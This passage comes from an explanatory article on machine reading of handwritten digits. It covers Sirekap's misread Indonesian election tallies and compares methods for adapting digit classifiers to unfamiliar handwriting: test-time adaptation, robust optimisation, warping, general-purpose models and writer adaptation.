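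Two studies suggest that crosses were common on the forms. Syifa, Sujatmoko and Wibowo (2024), in *Pengolahan Citra Digital*, built a reader for digits cut from real tally sheets. It had an eleventh class, X, which also covered overwritten digits, and it dropped any X at the front of a number. Rahmadhani, Ermatita and Stiawan (2025), in *Recognition of Illegible Digits on Indonesian Election C1 Forms*, list X among the characters that Sirekap often misread. Neither study shows that a cross caused the 884, but crosses would also explain the 817 at the same station, since the same person probably marked both boxes.

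The extra digits in 748 and 160 could have a similar cause if staff started writing in the first box and left the last one unused. The figure of 136,188 probably has another cause, because reading three boxes once each can't produce six digits.

People noticed these errors because they were large, so the examples are not a random sample. An extra 8 in the hundreds box adds 800 votes. The tallies that JagaSuara found to be too high were over by an average of 123 votes, so at most 15% of them could have had this fault. The share may have been larger in the first days, since JagaSuara said the errors already corrected were more extreme.

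Syifa and colleagues' results suggest that the photographs were usually clear enough to read. Their program, trained on digits from the forms themselves, found 98.3% of the characters in its test images, and 98% of its answers were correct. The test had only 590 characters, which came from the same collection as the training images. Rahmadhani and colleagues asked 300 people to recopy characters that Sirekap had misread, some of them slanted, upside down or on crumpled paper. A convolutional network scored 95% on its training images but only 70% on the test images. Adding two penalties on large weights raised the test score to 78%. These copies were probably harder to read than typical tally sheets.

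Rejecting totals higher than a station's number of registered voters could have kept the worst misreadings off the website. The three Cianjur tallies add up to 213 votes on paper and 1,923 on the website. VOI's *KPU Finds Disadvantage Of The 2024 Election Sirekap Data* gives the example of a station with 300 registered voters and 800 votes. Ted Hilbert, who heads a constitutional rights group, told Anindya that the app lacked basic safeguards such as this check. The check would still have missed an error at a station in Aceh, where the app read 173 as 73 and lowered the total from 207 to a plausible 107. Sending low-confidence readings to a person might have caught some errors of this kind.

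### Adapting a network to unlabelled tallies

In *Exploring Test Time Adaptation On The Indonesian Presidential 2024 Election Dataset*, an undergraduate thesis at Gadjah Mada University, Radithya (2025) reverse-engineered the Android app and tested its model on digits from the election. The model classified only 18% of them correctly. Radithya also adapted small networks trained on MNIST to the election images using TENT and SHOT, two methods that need no labels. The best accuracy was 74% with TENT and 79% with SHOT.

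The app's accuracy in actual use can't have been as low as 18%. At that rate, it would have read only 0.18³, or 0.6%, of three-digit tallies correctly, and almost every station would have had wrong results. The 18% may be due to an imperfect reconstruction of the app's preprocessing, unusually difficult test digits, or both. Because the 74% and 79% come from different networks, comparing them with the 18% does not show how much the adaptation helped.

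*Tent* (2020) describes the first method, whose name is short for "test entropy". Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of digit k. If the network gives 3 and 8 a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. TENT adjusts the network so that its average entropy on the new images falls.

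As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, TENT changes only two numbers for each feature, in what are called batch normalisation layers. These layers turn a feature's value x into

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the numbers that TENT adjusts. The program passes a batch of new images through the network, calculating μ and σ from that batch. It computes the average entropy of the answers, changes every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

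Recalculating μ and σ alone can help. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on MNIST, but paler ink halves both on the election photographs. A value of 1.5 is half a standard deviation below the MNIST mean but one standard deviation above the mean for the photographs, so with the new μ and σ, the layer treats it like a 3 on MNIST. The original LeNet-5 has no batch normalisation layers, so Radithya had to add them, and TENT's accuracy depended heavily on their position.

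TENT makes the network more confident whether or not its answers are right. If the network assigns an unfamiliar eight a 60% probability of being a 3 and a 40% probability of being an 8, lowering the entropy tends to raise the probability of 3. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that methods of this kind can accumulate errors as they adapt. Some later versions skip images with high entropy, because learning from them can reduce accuracy.

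SHOT, short for "source hypothesis transfer", keeps the network's last layer fixed and retrains the layers before it, so that the features of the new images better match what the last layer expects. Like TENT, it rewards confident answers, but it also rewards variety across the whole set of images. Otherwise, the network could reach zero entropy by calling every image a 3. SHOT tries to increase

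H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(probabilities for each image).

This difference is 0 if the network classifies both images as threes with 100% probability, and 0.69 if it classifies one as a three and the other as an eight, each with 100% probability.

SHOT also creates provisional labels. For each digit, it averages the features of all the images, weighting each image by the network's predicted probability that it shows that digit. It then labels each image with the digit whose average is closest, trains on these labels, and recalculates them as the features change. The unfamiliar eight can get the right label if its features are closer to the average for eights than to the average for threes. Otherwise, the training reinforces the mistake.

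Rewarding variety works best when all ten digits are about equally common, which is not true of vote tallies. At a station with 300 voters, for example, the hundreds digit can't be higher than 3. This might be one reason SHOT's accuracy fluctuated with the amount of data in Radithya's experiments. Radithya also found that both methods were sensitive to their settings. Even 79% accuracy is far too low for an election, since about half of all three-digit tallies would contain an error.

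### The rulings and the app's return

In early March, the commission stopped showing Sirekap's vote figures to the public. VOI reported Idham as saying that inaccurate readings nobody had checked were creating prejudice. Fewer than 80% of stations had uploaded their data by then. In 2019, when staff entered the figures by hand, an earlier system had reached 92.2%.

On 22 April, the Constitutional Court rejected both lawsuits. According to Anindya, the court found no evidence of fraud but said Sirekap needed improvement and an independent audit before anyone used it again. In August, the ethics council issued warnings to six commissioners. It ruled that they should have let staff at all levels correct the presidential figures and should have made sure the data were accurate before publishing them.

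Rumah Pemilu's *Sirekap's Evaluation and Recommendations for the 2024 Regional Elections* (2024) reports that JagaSuara's organisers also wanted polling staff to be able to correct the readings in future. The commission (KPU) kept the app and issued *Petunjuk Teknis Sirekap Pilkada 2024* (2024), a 39-page technical guide to using it in that year's elections for governors, regents and mayors.

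## Making classifiers read more kinds of handwriting

Sirekap's developers had supplemented MNIST with handwriting samples of their own. Collecting new examples is the most direct way to prepare a classifier for new writers, and it worked for Kodak in 1992, when it added crossed sevens to its training set. But collecting and labelling digits is slow, so researchers have also tried to make better use of the digits they already have, to start from models trained on a much wider range of images, and to read an unclear digit using other digits by the same person.

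### Collecting digits from more people

A random sample as small as MNIST's 539 training writers has about a one-in-three chance of missing a form of seven that one person in 500 uses. NIST collected handwriting from many more people, and Wagstaff counts 402,953 digits by 3,579 writers in QMNIST. With a random sample of that size, the chance falls to

(1 − 1/500)³⁵⁷⁹ = 0.0008.

This assumes the writers are a random sample of the people whose digits the classifier will read. QMNIST's additional writers all worked for the Census Bureau, so a habit taught in French schools could still be missing from their digits.

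Developers therefore need to know which forms the new population uses, and they can find out by looking through a sample of unlabelled digits. If a form makes up 1% of the population's digits, a sample of 300 digits by 300 different people has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including it at least once, and looking through the sample takes a few minutes. The developers can then recruit people who write the missing forms. It is less clear how many examples they need, since Kodak didn't report whether a few hundred crossed sevens would have worked as well as the 2,310 it added.

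Merging existing collections is cheaper, but in Seewald's tests it never brought the error on an unseen collection close to the usual MNIST level.

### Giving badly read digits more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, so a rare form has little influence. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead considers many possible mixtures of digits and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

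minimise over w [ maximum over P of the average loss on P ].

Here w stands for the network's weights and P for any distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the worst mixture gives each training image a weight proportional to

exp(loss / τ),

where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger allowed distance.

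Suppose a training set contains 30 snowman eights with a loss of 4.6 each and 59,970 other digits with a loss of 0.01 each. With τ = 1, each snowman eight gets a weight of 99.5 and each other digit a weight of 1.01, so the snowman eights' share of the total weight rises from 0.05% to 4.7%. But a mislabeled three also has a high loss, and the formula gives it just as much extra weight.

Reweighting also can't add a way of writing a digit that is missing from the training data. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, point out that when the distance is the KL divergence, any kind of image with zero probability in the training data also has zero probability in every mixture P.

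*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) replaced up to 10% of the MNIST training digits with typed digits in various fonts, so typed digits were rare rather than missing. Compared with ordinary training, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lowered the error on new typed digits by 1 to 2 percentage points and raised the error on handwritten ones by 0.1 to 0.2 points. At the midpoints of these ranges, DRO lowers the average error only if typed digits make up more than 9% of what the classifier reads (0.15 / (1.5 + 0.15)).

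DRO can also give extra weight to whole groups of images, such as all the characters by one writer. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, tried this in two settings. In one, they rotated MNIST digits by up to 130 degrees and treated each angle as a group. The two steepest angles had only 108 training images each, out of 32,292, and the test used the same angles as the training. In the other, the groups were writers of letters and digits, and the 35 test writers were not in the training data. The table shows the share of characters that the network classified correctly:

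| Training | Rotated digits, worst angle | New writers, worst writer | New writers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 62.9% | 80.1% |
| Equal weight for every group | 80.2% | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| Extra weight for the worst groups | 79.3% | 58.1% | 74.4% |

Extra weight helped with familiar angles but made the network worse at reading new writers, including the one it read worst. This is probably because the most difficult new writers don't resemble the most difficult writers in the training set, so concentrating on the latter lowers accuracy for everyone else. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies had tested this kind of DRO on the groups used in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) also tests on the writers it trains on, 100 in all, so its results are for the most difficult of those writers and don't show how well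 the method would work on new ones.

Two other methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison did better on new writers. Both train the network to produce features with similar distributions for every writer, which makes it harder to tell from the features who wrote a character. The lowest accuracy on any new writer rose to 65.3% with one method and 66.5% with the other, and average accuracy rose to about 82%.

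### Generating difficult digits

Wen and Yang tried to get beyond the training images by generating new ones. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder reduces each image to a few numbers, here eight, and a decoder turns the numbers back into an image. They adjusted the decoder to increase

(classifier's average loss on the generated images) − μ × (reconstruction error),

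trained the classifier on the images that resulted, and repeated both steps. The reconstruction error measures how badly the decoder reproduces real digits. Whenever it exceeds a set limit, the program raises μ, which pulls the decoder back towards realistic images. Without this term the decoder could raise the classifier's loss simply by producing blots.

Wen and Yang trained a small classifier on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested it on MNIST and USPS. These are the accuracies:

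| Training | MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 60.2% |
| Slight random noise added to the images | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| DRO by reweighting (KL divergence) | 86.9% | 63.9% |
| DRO with generated images | 85.3% | 71.8% |

The generated images improved accuracy on USPS by almost 12 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on MNIST. But Wen and Yang's classifier was weak, with only eight units in its hidden layer and input images of 14 by 14 pixels. Seewald's convolutional network, trained on all of MNIST without any form of DRO, misread only about 1.2% of the same part of USPS. A developer starting from a classifier as weak as Wen and Yang's would gain far more from a better network and more training images than from DRO.

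Image preparation may also explain part of the gap between the two collections. Wen and Yang enlarged each USPS image to 30 pixels, placed it on a 48-pixel background and shrank the result to 14 pixels. A digit that filled its original image ends up 8.75 pixels tall, while a full-height MNIST digit shrunk to the same format is 10 pixels tall. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the classifier learning to read smaller digits, and the overall accuracy doesn't show whether it learned any new forms.

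### Warping the digits already collected

Augmentation adds altered copies of training images, such as rotated or shifted ones, so it doesn't require handwriting from new people. For digits, the best-known method is elastic warping, which Simard, Steinkraus and Platt introduced in 2003. It distorts a digit as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet.

The program first draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for every pixel, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement. Used directly, these would scatter the ink, because neighbouring pixels would move in unrelated directions. So the program smooths them by replacing each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it. The weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the smoothed numbers, u and v, by a scale α and builds the new image from the old one:

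new(x, y) = old(x + α × u(x, y), y + α × v(x, y)).

The position on the right usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the values of the four nearest ones.

A common choice is σ = 4 pixels and α = 34. Smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the random numbers from 0.58 to about 0.04, because positive and negative ones largely cancel out. After scaling by α, a typical pixel moves by about 1.4 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Points close together move almost equally, so strokes bend but don't break. If σ were very large, the whole digit would shift as one piece.

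LeCun and colleagues' table of MNIST results includes a convolutional network that Simard and colleagues trained on distorted digits. It misread 0.6% of the test digits when trained with simpler distortions, such as rotation and slanting, and 0.4% when trained with elastic warping. In the same table, a network without convolutional layers misread 1.6% when trained without distortion and 0.7% when trained with elastic warping.

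Those test digits came from the same groups of writers as the training digits. Seewald's convolutional network was also trained partly on warped copies, but it still classified the students' digits much less accurately than the MNIST digits.

Warping can't turn one form into another if the two differ in how their strokes connect. For example, it can't turn an eight drawn in a single stroke into one with a blank gap between the loops. A horizontal line through that gap would cross the new image from left edge to right edge without touching ink. The warp fills each point on this line from a point in the old image, and because the displacements change smoothly, those old points form an unbroken curve. That curve would have to pass between the loops of the original eight without touching ink, which is impossible because the loops are joined.

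A warp also can't open the top of a closed four or add a crossbar to a plain seven. It can change the sizes of an eight's loops and make them rounder, so warped copies of ordinary eights may prepare a network for eights drawn as two touching circles, but not for those with a gap between the circles. Very strong warps can fold the image over itself or fade a thin line until it breaks, but they also make many digits unreadable.

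To add a new form of a digit without collecting examples, a program has to change the strokes themselves. It could draw a bar across the stems of existing sevens, or draw eights as two circles of random sizes with a random gap between them, using lines as thick as MNIST's. Someone has to think of the form first, and check that the changed strokes haven't turned one digit into another. Models that infer strokes from images, such as DooD, could in principle vary the strokes automatically, but the results would need a similar check.

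Research on text recognition suggests that artificial handwriting should be used carefully as training data. *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Simon, Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on two kinds of artificial handwriting. Text rendered in computer fonts is easy to produce but differs noticeably from real handwriting. Networks that imitate people's handwriting produce more realistic examples, but only a fraction of these examples consistently improve recognition, and without careful filtering they can make it worse.

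### Training on a much wider range of images

A developer can also start from a model trained on images of all kinds, hoping that those images include the unfamiliar handwriting. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested this idea with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify digits without training for the task. A researcher writes one caption for each digit, and CLIP outputs the digit whose caption best matches the image.

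CLIP read 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, but a simple linear classifier trained on MNIST's raw pixels did better. CLIP's training set contained about 400 million images, yet when its developers searched the set for images similar to MNIST's digits, they found almost none. The size of the training set did not make up for this shortage of handwritten digits. CLIP did well on text produced by a computer, which was common in its training data.

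Newer models combine an image network with a language model and can transcribe an entire handwritten page. *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 of them on handwritten text, tables and formulas, and the best scored 71.85%. This score covers much more than digits, so a model can lose marks on a formula or table even if it reads every digit correctly.

In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on four invented medical forms, and nine of these models on 49 real forms from South African maternity clinics. Busy staff had often written outside the boxes or used their own abbreviations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the dates and numbers that staff had filled in, getting 77% exactly right on a typical form. If every error came from a misread digit and each entry had six digits, that would mean about 96% accuracy per digit (0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78).

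The models' accuracy on digits was probably higher than their scores, because an answer also had to be in the required format. Models often replaced a decimal comma with a full stop, and clinics wrote the units of blood sugar in different ways. The instructions also made a large difference. With a simpler set, Sonnet's score fell from 77% to 38%, while GPT 5.4's rose from 39% to 79%. The handwriting was the same both times, so most of this change must have come from something other than digit recognition. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are a little out of date.

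Such a model probably has an advantage over an MNIST classifier on rare forms of digits, because its training data may well include crossed sevens and snowman eights from letters, worksheets and photographs. It can also use the rest of the page. For example, a child's date of birth can rule out one reading of a year. But context helps less with numbers than with words, because a misread digit usually gives another possible number, while most misread letters result in a word that doesn't exist.

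Relying on what is plausible can also hide errors. Pather and colleagues found that the models gave no warning when they couldn't read an entry. They left the field blank, gave the most plausible value or made one up. Even the most careful model, GPT 5.4, filled in 6% of the fields that staff had left empty, an error similar to the extra digits in Sirekap's vote tallies. A hospital or election office can't count on such a model to flag the entries a person should check.

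Neither benchmark tests unfamiliar digit forms separately, and no published test of recent general-purpose models seems to either. Comparing a model's errors on plain and crossed sevens written by the same people would be an easy first step.

### Using a writer's other digits

Wagstaff's example of an ambiguous digit, which could be a five or a nine, becomes easier to read next to a clear nine by the same person. Suppose that, across all writers, one five in ten and one nine in ten look like the ambiguous digit, and that fives and nines are equally common. Without further information, the chance that it is a five is 50%. Now suppose that people who write nines like the clear one produce the ambiguous shape in only one nine out of 100. The chance that the digit is a five becomes

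0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%.

Comparing a digit with others by the same writer helps only if people write consistently. Beaulac and Rosenthal's results suggest that they do, since their networks could often identify a writer from a single digit. The comparison also requires the right digits. If a digit could be a five or a nine, for example, the writer's other digits must include a five or a nine. In a random five-digit number, the chance that at least one of the other four digits is a five or a nine is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Wagstaff tested only classifiers that read each digit separately, so their errors don't show how much such comparisons would help.

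Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on mixed letters and digits, using up to 50 unlabelled characters from each new writer. Their most successful method on these writers, like TENT, uses batch normalisation layers to rescale the features. Each training batch contains characters by only one person, so the network learns to classify characters whose features have been rescaled to suit that person. For a new writer, the program recalculates the means and standard deviations from that person's characters but, unlike TENT, leaves the network's weights unchanged.

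Average accuracy on the 35 new writers rose from 80.1% with ordinary training to 85.7%, and accuracy on the worst writer rose from 62.9% to 72.6%. Recalculating the statistics for a network trained in the usual way, with writers mixed in each batch, gave only 81.1% and 66.9%, so most of the benefit came from grouping the training data by writer.

In one example, an unclear character could be a 2 or an a. The adapted network answered "2" when given only two of the writer's characters, but correctly answered "a" when given 50, which included both 2s and a's. The results don't show how much the method would help with digits alone. A classifier that reads both letters and digits also has to separate pairs such as O and 0, for which the writer's other characters are especially useful. Some of the improvement may also come from adjusting to a thick or faint pen.

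Labelled samples let a classifier learn a new form directly. To read a line of text, the network built by Simon and colleagues also receives up to nine other lines by the same writer, with correct transcriptions. It numbers the different characters in these lines in order of appearance, so if "a" is the fourth new character, every "a" becomes number four. The network then matches each shape in the new line to one of the numbered characters, or to none of them, and a program converts the numbers back into letters. Because the numbering changes with every set of lines, the network can't just memorise what an "a" looks like and has to compare shapes.

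In principle, this would let a network read a person's snowman eights after a single labelled example, but the measured improvement on text was modest. Simon and colleagues combined this network with a conventional one, choosing the more confident answer for each character. On a collection of English handwriting, the character error rate fell from 4.22% for the conventional network alone to 3.92% for the combination with nine labelled lines. On a French collection, it fell from 2.91% to 2.34%. A single labelled line brought almost no improvement, and for some writers the conventional network did as well or better on its own.

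*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Writer Adaptation for Real-World Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (Silva, Marqueses and Ilao, 2026) uses a simpler approach, which is to continue training an existing network on one person's labelled formulas. Two people each wrote 71 formulas on a screen and again on paper, and one of them also wrote a hurried set. After training on 20 formulas from a set, the network read more of the 46 test formulas perfectly in four of the five sets. The largest increase was from 50.0% to 63.5%, or about six formulas. In the fifth set, the share fell from 91.3% to 89.6%. The original network had misread four formulas in that set, and the adapted network misread one more in four of five training runs.

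Such results come from only two writers, so they are weak evidence about people in general. Silva and colleagues also adapted the network to 64 people from an existing collection, and the share of formulas read perfectly fell by 0.37% on average. For 61 of these people they had only seven formulas to train on, which may be too few. A program could guard against such losses by holding back a few of each person's labelled samples and using the adapted network only if it reads them better than the original does. With so few samples, though, chance would often decide the comparison.

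### What each approach requires

The approaches differ in what a developer has to obtain from the new population:

| Approach | Labelled examples | Knowledge of its forms | Several samples per writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting new digits | Yes | Useful for recruiting | No |
| Reweighting | No | No | No |
| Elastic warping | No | No | No |
| Drawing new forms by program | No | Yes | No |
| General-purpose model | No | No | No |
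| Adapting without labels | No | No | Yes |
| Adapting with labels | Yes, from each writer | No | Yes |

Reweighting and elastic warping need no handwriting samples from the new population, but both depend on the forms already in the training set. Zhang and colleagues' method and reweighting by writer also need training data that record who wrote each character, as QMNIST does.

Whether it is practical to adapt a classifier to each writer often depends on how many characters that person writes. A clinic where the same nurses fill in hundreds of forms could label one page from each nurse and benefit for years. A postal sorting machine may see only one postcode from each sender, so its developers would do better to collect or draw the missing digit shapes in advance. In Indonesia, staff at each polling station wrote at most nine digits for the presidential tallies. On rotated MNIST digits,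 Zhang and colleagues' methods came close to their full accuracy after fewer than ten images, but all the digits in a batch shared the same rotation. Nine digits by one person show the pen's thickness and the writing's slant, but if none of them is a seven, they give little indication of whether that person crosses sevens.
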